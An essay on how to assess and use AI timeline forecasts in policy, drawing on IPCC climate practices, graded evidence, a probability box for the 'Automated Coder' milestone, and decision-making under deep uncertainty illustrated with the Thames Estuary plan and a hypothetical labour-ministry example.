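Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to using even a range of estimates for the risk that AI will cause human extinction. There are no similar past events from which to calculate a rate. There is also no tested theory like the physics behind asteroid risk, and they consider forecasts based on the brain's computation far more tenuous. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

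A good record on other questions would not show which forecaster to trust. Kapoor and Narayanan imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. Telling them apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one widely used scoring rule and about a trillion under the squared penalty. They also argue that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts people's freedom, and that a numerical guess doesn't provide them.

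Some critics think this is a mistake about what probabilities are. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, calls it a "misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology", since a Bayesian probability expresses a degree of belief and needs no record of similar events. This defends using probabilities in private reasoning, but it does less to answer the point about government, because an official can hold a coherent belief and still be unable to justify it to the people who would bear the burden.

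Kapoor and Narayanan want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on the essay makes a stronger reply, asking why those policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. If the estimates are as unreliable as the essay argues, governments can't rule out the high ones. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is a judgement about probability and needs the same kind of support as a risk estimate.

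Kapoor and Narayanan's objection has less force against AI timelines. They accept forecasts of milestones, because people can check them and forecasters can build up a record, but they warn that the milestones are often too easy or too vague to guide policy. A Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity" stood at 96% for arrival before 2040, but parity was defined by exam performance. They agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy. They also ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, so that policymakers can judge the justification. For a mixture of models, that explanation would have to include the weights.

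## Which climate practices carry over to AI timelines, with a worked example

Climate assessors have had more than thirty years to learn how to explain models, weights and judgements to governments. AI forecasters can copy some of their practices now, but others depend on conditions that AI forecasting does not yet meet.

### How far the two fields resemble each other

Each field has a few influential models, and many of them are related. Climate modellers borrow code from one another. In AI, Tom Davidson's 2023 model extended Ajeya Cotra's, and Thomas Kwa's is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. The researchers overlap too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest capability measurements in November. Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote it, had earlier written the *AI 2027* timelines model with Eli Lifland.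 When Cotra wrote about METR's findings at Anthropic, she had help or comments from Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland. Close contact helps researchers catch mistakes, but five published forecasts may therefore provide much less evidence than five independent ones would.

Forecasters in both fields also correct their models by judgement. AR5 applied one correction to a whole range, while each of the AI Futures Project's forecasters makes their own. Brendan Halstead thought the model allowed too many slow transitions from the Automated Coder (AC) to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), because it leaves out AI's help in developing chips. In each simulated run, Halstead capped that transition at ten, five or two years, or left it uncapped, with equal chances. Halstead also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for unknown bottlenecks.

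The fields differ more in their foundations. Climate models start from established physics, such as the conservation of energy. AI forecasters have some reliable regularities, and Sarma and colleagues see predictive value in computing trends and in scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with larger training runs. But there is no theory of how capable AI must be before a company would rather lose its programmers than the AI. One of the *AI 2027* forecasters conceded to a critic that climate change suits grounded quantitative modelling better than AGI does, but added, while disclaiming expertise, that climate researchers also seem to argue about parameter values on qualitative grounds.

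Climate modellers can test a model against 170 years of temperature records, while AI forecasters have only a few years of comparable measurements. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, after which they no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. Kinniment and colleagues find that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The field also lacks resolved forecasts of AGI, so nobody knows how often a forecaster's 80% range contains the actual arrival date.

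AI milestones have no agreed unit, unlike warming. In their November post, Lifland and colleagues describe TED-AI once as AI that can automate all white-collar work and once as AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. An AI that did white-collar work adequately and cheaply could meet the first description without meeting the second.

Dozens of climate models run the same experiments, whereas a handful of small organisations produce most of the detailed AI timelines. The pace also differs. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, counts six IPCC assessment reports in 37 years. Kokotajlo moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) at least a year earlier in under three months. Sarma and colleagues argue that even annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s.

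These differences decide which practices AI forecasters can use:

| Climate practice | What it requires | Use for AI timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Grading evidence and agreement | Published reasoning from people who study the question | Possible now, where companies release the evidence |
| Drawing a probability box | Several defensible forecasts of the same event | Possible now |
| Forecasting separately under each policy | A clear statement of the assumed policy | Partly in use |
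| Running the same experiments on every model | Models that accept the same inputs | Possible with some work |
| Weighting models by past performance | Many forecasts that have come due | Too early for arrival dates |
| Multiplying independent lines of evidence | Measurements with mostly unrelated errors | Too early |
| Line-by-line government approval | Years between reports | Too slow |

Common experiments may be the most neglected of these practices. Every modelling group could start from the same data and run three cases: computing grows on trend, computing stays frozen from January 2027, and AI gives no help with research. Comparing the first and third cases would show how much of each forecast depends on AI accelerating its own development. The AI Futures Project could probably run the case with frozen computing already, because in August it began to simulate the leading model's training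 run, partly to predict the effects of policies that restrict computing.

### Five statements with grades

The grades below apply the IPCC's rules for evidence and agreement, as an illustration, to research published by early December 2026. No panel of experts has reviewed these grades.

| Statement | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The length of well-specified software tasks that AI can complete has grown at least exponentially | Medium | High | High |
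| AI now speeds up research at leading AI companies | Medium | High | High |
| AI makes Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast | Limited | Low | None assigned |
| Automated AI research, without more chips, would produce AI better than experts in every field | Limited | Low | None assigned |
| AC will arrive before 2030 if development goes as fast as is technically feasible | Limited | Medium | Low |

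**Task lengths.** The doubling time for task lengths has shortened, whereas an exponential trend would have a constant one. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time on METR's tasks at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, or growth of 3.3, 3.9 and 6.5 times a year. The statement that task lengths are growing "at least exponentially" therefore gets high agreement, but a statement about the exact curve would not.

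The evidence rates only medium because so much of it comes from one set of tasks, and the result depends heavily on which tasks a tester chooses. As an extreme example, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take people years or decades, provided the results are easy to check and the tasks need few new ideas. It expects the time horizon at a 90% success rate to be nearer hours or days. A graded statement about task length therefore needs to specify both the kind of task and the success rate.

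Benchmark trends, interviews, staff surveys and METR's study of programmers all suggest that AI speeds up research. Even Tadepalli, who rejects the large estimates, accepts that there is some speedup. The evidence would rate as robust if outsiders could check more of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

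**The size of the speedup.** The sources no longer agree once the statement specifies how large the speedup is. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold of overall progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. The company wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra, using METR's public findings, thinks it already has.

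Staff surveys do little to settle the question. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found problems with the sample size, framing and question design of a staff survey. It concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

Better surveys would not settle the dispute over model structure. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast without speeding up other work. If extra code can partly substitute for other work, a standard economic formula gives a rise in output to 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times its original level. If every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, output rises to only about 1.8 times its original level. The IPCC tells its assessment teams to explain such disputes instead of assigning a confidence level when evidence is limited and agreement is low.

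Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. That continued acceleration depends on the software-only feedback loop that Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about.

A simplified version of the AI Futures Model shows what the loop depends on. If S is the efficiency of AI software and chips stay fixed, then

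growth rate of S ∝ S^(m − β)

Here m is how many times AI's research taste doubles for each doubling of S, and β measures how much harder further improvements become. Progress accelerates if m is larger than β and slows if m is smaller. Lifland's inputs to an earlier version of the model gave a 38% chance of acceleration through research taste alone.

Mowshowitz notes that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns. That is some evidence against a large β, but Anthropic was not working with a fixed stock of chips. The statement also covers "every field", and even if the loop accelerated, the systems it produced might not be able to master law or biology without new data from those fields. Both the evidence and the agreement are too weak to assign the statement a confidence level.

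Forecasters who build detailed models mostly expect AC to arrive within a few years, which justifies a rating of medium agreement. The evidence is limited because the models share assumptions and no one has seen which measurements correspond to AC. The finding is important enough to include in an assessment even at low confidence, but the IPCC's rules would not allow a full probability distribution for it, and a probability box fits the evidence better.

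### A probability box for the Automated Coder

The box takes the three August 2026 forecasts and, at each percentile, runs from the earliest date to the latest:

| Percentile | Earliest | Latest | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | January 2027 (Kokotajlo and Halstead) | June 2027 (Lifland) | 5 months |
| 50th | November 2027 (Kokotajlo) | January 2030 (Lifland) | 2 years 2 months |
| 90th | April 2030 (Kokotajlo) | October 2070 (Lifland) | 40 years 6 months |

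An assessor following AR6's method for sea level would quote the range from the earliest 10th percentile to the latest 90th, January 2027 to October 2070. Each forecaster gives at least an 80% chance that AC will arrive in that range. The range is too wide to plan around, but the top row is useful because its dates are close together. All three forecasters give at least a 10% chance of AC by June 2027, so a planner who worries about a 10% chance does not have to decide which of them to believe.

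The box can also give probabilities by date. Lifland gives AC a 50% chance of arriving by January 2030, Halstead 60% and Kokotajlo nearly 90%. An equal-weight average would be about 66%. The box would instead report the range, 50 to 90%, so nobody would have to defend a choice of weights.

Halstead's forecast is never the only one at either end of a range, so removing it would leave the table's dates unchanged. Removing Lifland's would move the latest 90th percentile from 2070 to 2050. With so few forecasts, each end of a range reflects the views of only one or two people.

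Including an outside team can greatly widen the spread of forecasts. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic published final forecasts for the superhuman coder with medians of 2030 and 2028, and three forecasters from FutureSearch gave 2033. A box around all these medians spans five years. Without FutureSearch it spans two, about the same as in August 2026. The August box may look narrow partly because nobody from outside the AI Futures Project contributed to it.

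### What the box leaves out

AR6's sea-level box enclosed methods that treat ice sheets differently. The AI box encloses three people using one simulation, so its width comes from their inputs, their weights on three ways of estimating what AC requires, and their corrections. It does not cover these possibilities, except where a forecaster allowed for them by judgement:

- Data becomes scarce. The model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, and Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would delay AC a little.
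- AI becomes technically skilled faster than it becomes reliable, which Halstead thinks could slow the growth in uplift.
- Training computation stops being a good guide to capability. The AI Futures Project itself calls the idea of a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught", yet all three curves depend on it.
- AC needs a new method that larger training runs will not supply.
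- Governments or companies deliberately slow development. The forecasts exclude this by design.

The simplest fix would be to add other models' forecasts to the table, but only if they are for the same event. Kwa's median of 2032 is for the automation of 99% of AI research and development, so including it would mix disagreement about dates with a difference in how the event is defined.

The August box's other weakness was how quickly it went out of date. By November, all the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a deliberate slowdown. SAR comes after AC in their model, so their medians for AC could be no later than December 2027. The latest median had been January 2030, so it had moved at least two years earlier in under three months. An assessor who had published the box would have needed to withdraw it before most policymakers had read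 it.

### Observations that would separate the models

An observation helps to choose between models only if they give it different probabilities. These would bear on the main structural disputes:

| Observation | If AI progress keeps compounding | If something limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index over its next several models | Rises faster with each release | Settles at a steady rate after one jump |
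| Progress at a company whose experimental computing stays flat | Continues to accelerate | Slows while researchers wait for chips |
| AI's research taste on questions that take months to check | Close to its taste on quickly checked questions | Far behind it |
| Controlled trials of programmers, repeated every few months | Uplift grows at least as fast as forecasters expect | Uplift levels off as the remaining tasks get harder |
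| Performance outside AI research once AI does most AI research | Improves without much new data from each field | Waits for new data |

The research-taste test matters because the November version of the AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's estimate, typically assumes that AI already matched a median researcher in September. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste, but only on tasks with verifiable answers. A similar result on slower, messier questions would support the filtered model, and a poor result would count heavily against it.

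The uplift trials could produce results soonest. Kokotajlo's August medians start at an uplift of 2x, with (uplift − 1) doubling every five months, which implies 3x by mid-January 2027 and 5x by mid-June. A well-designed trial in June that found 2.5x would be hard to reconcile with that path. Forecasters should publish their probabilities for such results in advance, since almost any result can look compatible with a flexible model afterwards.

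### Whether the grades would mean anything

In a field this young, two careful assessors could grade the same evidence differently. One might call the evidence for Anthropic's speedup "medium" because METR saw far more than it could publish. But METR acknowledges that much of the unpublished evidence is ambiguous, so seeing it might not change the grade. Assessors could grade separately before they confer, then publish the spread of those grades. If five chose "limited" and one chose "medium", readers would know roughly how arbitrary the grade was.

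Precise forecasts involve the same kind of judgement. One of the *AI 2027* forecasters defended intuitive estimates as common and often useful, for example in intelligence analysis. A commenter disagreed because forecasters get little feedback on their intuitions about unprecedented events. The commenter suggested that anyone who can't say why a median should be 40 rather than 50 should include both numbers. Both positions are reasonable. A grade beside a number lets a forecaster use intuition without implying that it is accurate to the month.

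A harder objection to answer is that agreement among so few forecasters means little. Three colleagues who share a simulation and read one another's work could agree completely and all be wrong. An assessor could report agreement separately for two groups, the people who build timeline models and a larger panel such as the Forecasting Research Institute's. Most panel members will not have studied the models closely, so their views cannot replace independent modelling. But a large gap between the groups would be worth reporting. Sarma and colleagues think structured disagreement matters more than consensus, and want to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values.

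Readers may also ignore the grades. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post for the scenario, explained that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, and suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The year in the title stayed the same, and one forum commenter later argued that "AI 2027–2047" would have made the uncertainty harder to miss. The sea-level example supports the commenter, since people repeated AR4's 59 cm far more reliably than the qualification beside it. A box at least puts the disagreement in the part of a forecast that people copy, but nobody should assume that readers would understand it until that has been tested.

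### Who could run an assessment

Rishi Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, should organise scientific consensus on AI policy, starting with pilots modelled on the IPCC. Researchers and companies already produce evidence, and the International AI Safety Report synthesises it, but Bommasani treats forming consensus as a separate task. NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in person in 2024, and others could take part through its existing online reviewing system. Bommasani considers the international AI summits too political for this work.

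The proposal concerns policy in general, and timelines would be a difficult place to start. People who are good at building AI are not necessarily good at forecasting it, as the large effects of question wording in surveys of AI researchers suggest. NeurIPS also depends heavily on the AI industry for funding, and many of its attendees work in the industry. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage these conflicts of interest as it does those in peer review, but that may be harder when the finding concerns how fast its sponsors are progressing.

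METR has better access to the evidence, and it publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's August risk report. Still, METR would have to grade its own measurements, and some of its staff also publish forecasts. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report have wider authority, but they would struggle to update a forecast every few months.

No one organisation has the access, independence and speed the task needs, so dividing it seems more promising. Evaluators such as METR could supply measurements, and several modelling groups could run common experiments. A separate team at a university or research institute could grade the results each quarter, and the UN panel could use those grades in its slower reports. Sarma and colleagues similarly want institutions that are independent of the organisations whose futures they predict and spread across universities, civil society and governments.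 The grading team would still depend on AI companies for its most important data, and the companies could keep that data from the public, as Anthropic did.

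## What separating the models would change for policymakers

Even with quarterly grades for AI forecasts, a ministry would still have to act while the forecasters disagreed. Flood and water planners have faced this problem for years, using methods they call decision-making under deep uncertainty. Uncertainty is deep when the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, which model is right, how likely each outcome is, or how much each outcome matters.

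### Planning before anyone settles on a model

Governments often ask experts for a best forecast and then choose the policy that suits it. In *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, Robert Lempert and colleagues warn that this "predict-then-act" approach can reward experts for sounding more certain than they are. Planners using deep-uncertainty methods start with the policies and test each one against many plausible futures to find the conditions under which it fails. They prefer a policy that does tolerably well in all of those futures to one that is ideal for a single forecast, and they decide in advance which observations should make them change policy.

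The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used one of these methods, robust decision making, to look for ways to make the Colorado River Basin's water supply less vulnerable. Dutch flood planners use another, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, which maps sequences of measures and the points where planners could switch between them. Both methods rely on people being able to agree on what to do next even if they disagree about the future. Kokotajlo and Erdil similarly agree that society needs a workable plan whichever of them is right.

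The IPCC came to these methods gradually. Its second assessment, in 1995, tried to compare the costs of cutting emissions with the damages from climate change in monetary terms. The attempt broke down over how to value lives in rich and poor countries and how heavily to discount future harm. The third assessment advised governments to look for the best near-term course instead of the best course for the next hundred years. The fifth introduced adaptation pathways, and the sixth was the first to define deep uncertainty in its glossary.

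AR6 also stated with high confidence that these methods were helping people make timely decisions and avoid foreseeable harm. Lempert and colleagues want the seventh assessment to go further. They are not neutral, since most of them have written for the IPCC, and Lempert and Marjolijn Haasnoot helped develop the two methods described above.

### The Thames Estuary plan

London's plan for rising seas shows how such a method works over decades. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, first published the plan in 2012. According to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the plan set out several pathways and a procedure for switching between them as climate projections change.

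The main decision concerns the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that closes against storm tides. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the end of the century, from upgrading the barrier to building a new one downstream. The agency will choose one by 2040 so that it can be working by 2070. Until then, the agency needs rights to the land for every option, which costs money but prevents housing development from ruling any of them out.

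The agency has also fixed how high the walls and embankments must be in each phase of the plan. If the sea rises faster than expected, only the deadlines change. Engineers can therefore start designing a wall before anyone settles how fast Antarctica will lose ice. Policymakers planning for AI could similarly prepare for a stated ability, such as AI that can do most office work, and let the date move.

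The Environment Agency checks its indicators for the Thames Estuary 2100 plan every five years and updates the plan every ten (*Taking an adaptive approach*). The first full review brought the deadline for raising the upstream defences forward from 2065 to 2050, and the barrier decision from 2050 to 2040 (*Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*). Two of the options had looked best in 2012, but their advantage had mostly gone by the review, so keeping the others open had been worthwhile.

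Some of the signals have been hard to interpret. Frequent closures leave less time for maintenance, so the agency had set a limit of 50 a year. The barrier reached it for the first time in the winter of 2013–14, according to Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier’s extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans* (2014), and London's mayor called for a review. But heavy rain flowing down the river had caused some of those closures, so the count did not reflect sea-level rise alone.

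In August 2026 the engineering institution IET relayed a Financial Times report that officials now expect to replace the barrier between 2050 and 2060, at a cost of at least £20 billion. Their reason is that the gates are closing more often than anticipated, according to the local news site Greenwich Wire (2026). The plan allows 30 years between choosing an option and having it in operation. With that lead time, a barrier due between 2050 and 2060 needs a decision between 2020 and 2030. The agency does not plan to finish reassessing the options until 2030. The hydrologist Hannah Cloke, quoted in PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*, wants a decision before 2040 and points out that the original barrier took 31 years after the North Sea flood that prompted it.

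### Two models and three options

Suppose a labour ministry wants to prepare for AI that could replace many office workers. Two hypothetical models estimate the chance that such AI arrives by 2030. Model A puts it at 80%, and Model B at 5%. If the AI arrives and the ministry has not prepared, the loss is 100. A full programme costs 30 and prevents the loss. A staged plan costs 5 and cuts the loss to 40, perhaps by drafting the laws and setting up the offices that a full programme would need.

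Under Model A, the staged plan has an expected cost of 5 + 80% × 40, or 37. The other expected costs in the table are calculated the same way. Regret is how much more an option costs than the best option under the same model.

| | Model A | Model B | Equal weights | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full programme now | 30 | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| Wait | 80 | 5 | 42.5 | 50 |
| Staged plan | 37 | 7 | 22 | 7 |

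The staged plan has the lowest expected cost for any weight on Model A between about 4% and 77%, even though it is not the best option under either model alone. Moving that weight from 25% to 75% shifts the median arrival date by more than a decade, but the ministry should still choose the staged plan.

A ministry that saw only the combined probability of 42.5% would also choose the staged plan, at the same expected cost of 22. Separating the models doesn't change this choice, but it gives the ministry a reason to find out which model is right and shows how much that knowledge is worth. If the ministry could learn this before choosing, it would pay 30 under Model A and 5 under Model B, or 17.5 on average. That is 4.5 less than 22, so the knowledge is worth up to 4.5, nearly as much as the staged plan costs.

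Real evidence is less decisive. In the earlier example of a test that AI might pass by 2028, a pass would raise the probability of arrival by 2030 to 72.5%, and the full programme would then cost 30, compared with 34 for the staged plan. After a failure, the probability would be 12.5%, and the staged plan would cost 10, still slightly less than waiting. The two results are equally likely, so the expected cost of choosing after the test is 20, which is 2 less than the expected cost of choosing without it.

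The ministry can get that benefit without waiting until 2028 to act. If the 5 it spends on the staged plan counts towards the full programme, it can begin the staged plan now and pay the other 25 only after a pass. The expected cost is again 20, and the ministry has some protection in the meantime.

But these savings are easily lost. If starting late raised the total cost of the full programme from 30 to 34, or left about 5.5 of the original loss in place, a pass would no longer be a reason to switch, and the test would be worth nothing.

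The result also depends on the invented costs, which favour the staged plan. If the staged plan left 60 of the loss instead of 40, its expected cost at equal weights would be 30.5, and the ministry should begin the full programme at once. The result depends on the decision rule too. A ministry that wants the smallest possible regret picks the staged plan, but one that applies maximin, which considers only the worst expected cost of each plan, picks the full programme, because its worst expected cost is 30 and the staged plan's is 37.

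### Which policies depend on the date

Some measures are worth taking under both models. Under both, a measure that removes the whole loss is better than doing nothing if it costs less than 5, and worse if it costs more than 80. The decision depends on which model is right only if the cost is between those figures.

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, sort real policies in a similar way. They think that governments, whatever their beliefs about timelines, should build technical expertise, forums for international coordination and the ability to test AI systems. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AI arrives early, and a wait-and-see approach to the workforce only if it arrives late. Governments should state such assumptions openly and plan to revisit them.

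They also match each kind of policy to the evidence that should prompt it:

| Policy area | What should prompt action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstrated ability, before release | AI that can help design a pathogen is a danger before anyone sells it |
| Research, computing and talent | No trigger; support continues throughout | These investments take years to mature, and stopping and restarting is costly |
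| Jobs and training | Measured changes in employment, wages and productivity | Governments can adjust as the effects appear, if the programmes already exist |

For security, Sarma and colleagues would plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building testing facilities too early is far less harmful than being caught unprepared. They do not apply this reasoning to every precaution. Early regulation can favour large companies over small ones and hold back defensive uses of AI. Its harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. In the worked example, someone worried about these harms would put the full programme at more than 30.

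They give two examples of triggers. Governments should revise plans that assume a long timeline if AI can complete software projects that take several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Whether the first trigger has been met depends heavily on how easily someone can check the project's results. To judge the second, governments would need data that AI companies can withhold, as Anthropic did.

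In the same review, Sarma and colleagues also advise against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has passed professional exams and exhausted benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI crosses them. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the trigger starts a review with a deadline and leaves the response open, as the Thames closures might have done.

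### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for preparations that depend less on forecasts. They regard AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this point about adaptation in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025.

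They favour many kinds of defence against AI risks, of which alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, is only one. They call resilience, broadly society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a defence that relies on keeping AI out of the wrong hands will not be enough. In the worked example, resilience would reduce the loss of 100, which helps no matter when the AI arrives.

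Some of this work addresses existing problems. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks. A power company that can keep running when its AI fails benefits this year, whether Model A or Model B is right.

Kapoor and colleagues also treat the obstacles to AI's effects as something governments can change. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they ask whether regulators could make trials faster without defeating their purpose. A forecast that assumes trial length won't change leaves out this policy choice.

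The case for resilience still depends partly on timelines. Reforming institutions takes years, and Kapoor and colleagues expect to have those years partly because they believe institutions will slow AI's effects. If Kokotajlo is right about 2027, many of the defences will be unfinished. Research by Kapoor and colleagues could help settle the dispute. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote, and the team plans to repeat the test regularly with newer models. If reviewers accept such papers in a later test, that would be a reason to build the defences faster.

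### Choosing a convenient model, or waiting for agreement

Lempert and colleagues point out that political actors can use uncertainty to delay action or to discredit scientists whose findings they dislike. Publishing the models separately would give them more figures to use this way. A minister who opposes spending could quote Model B's 5%, and one who wants emergency powers could quote Model A's 80%. Merging the models would not remove the temptation, since officials can already choose among forecasters. It would also carry a risk, because scientists who claim more certainty than they have can lose the public's trust.

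Publishing the weights at which the decision changes would help. In the worked example, a minister who wants to wait has to argue that Model A deserves less than about 4% of the weight, and a minister who wants the full programme now has to argue that it deserves more than about 77%. Both positions are possible, but other people can challenge them, whereas a minister who quotes only one model's forecast avoids that argument.

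Officials could still dispute the costs or commission a model that suits them. In this case, the staged plan would still have the smallest maximum regret if one side added a model that put the probability of arrival by 2030 at zero and the other added one that put it at 100%. The largest regret would rise to 15 for the staged plan, 30 for the full programme and 70 for waiting. With other costs, an extreme model could change the answer, so someone independent should decide which models to include.

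Disagreement among experts is also a weak reason to wait. At equal weights, waiting has the highest expected loss of the three options. Sarma and colleagues expect experts to keep disagreeing until AGI either arrives or clearly fails to, so a government that waits for consensus may wait until the decision no longer matters. Waiting for the result of a particular test by a particular date is more defensible, as long as the government has said how it will respond to each possible result.

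### When the signals come too late

A signal is useful only if it arrives early enough to act on. The Environment Agency has had decades to respond to rising water and may still have left the barrier decision late. Its review also found that planning the downstream upgrades takes 10 to 15 years, not the five the original plan allowed.

AI planners may have much less time, and a forecast can move by two years in under three months, as Lifland's did for the Automated Coder. Sarma and colleagues say that enhanced unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs take years to legislate and administer. They accept that many of their recommended preparations would not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines, and conclude that governments should start now and prioritise what they can finish quickly.

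Governments can shorten the delay by doing the slow parts in advance. A legislature could now pass an unemployment scheme that starts paying out when job losses reach a stated level. This automatic trigger would have the weaknesses that Sarma and colleagues describe, but a false alarm would cost some months of benefits, and the legislature could then end the payments. A trigger that shut down AI development would be much harder to reverse, which is a reason to have people review the evidence first. The review would need its own deadline, shorter than the time available to respond under the models' forecasts.
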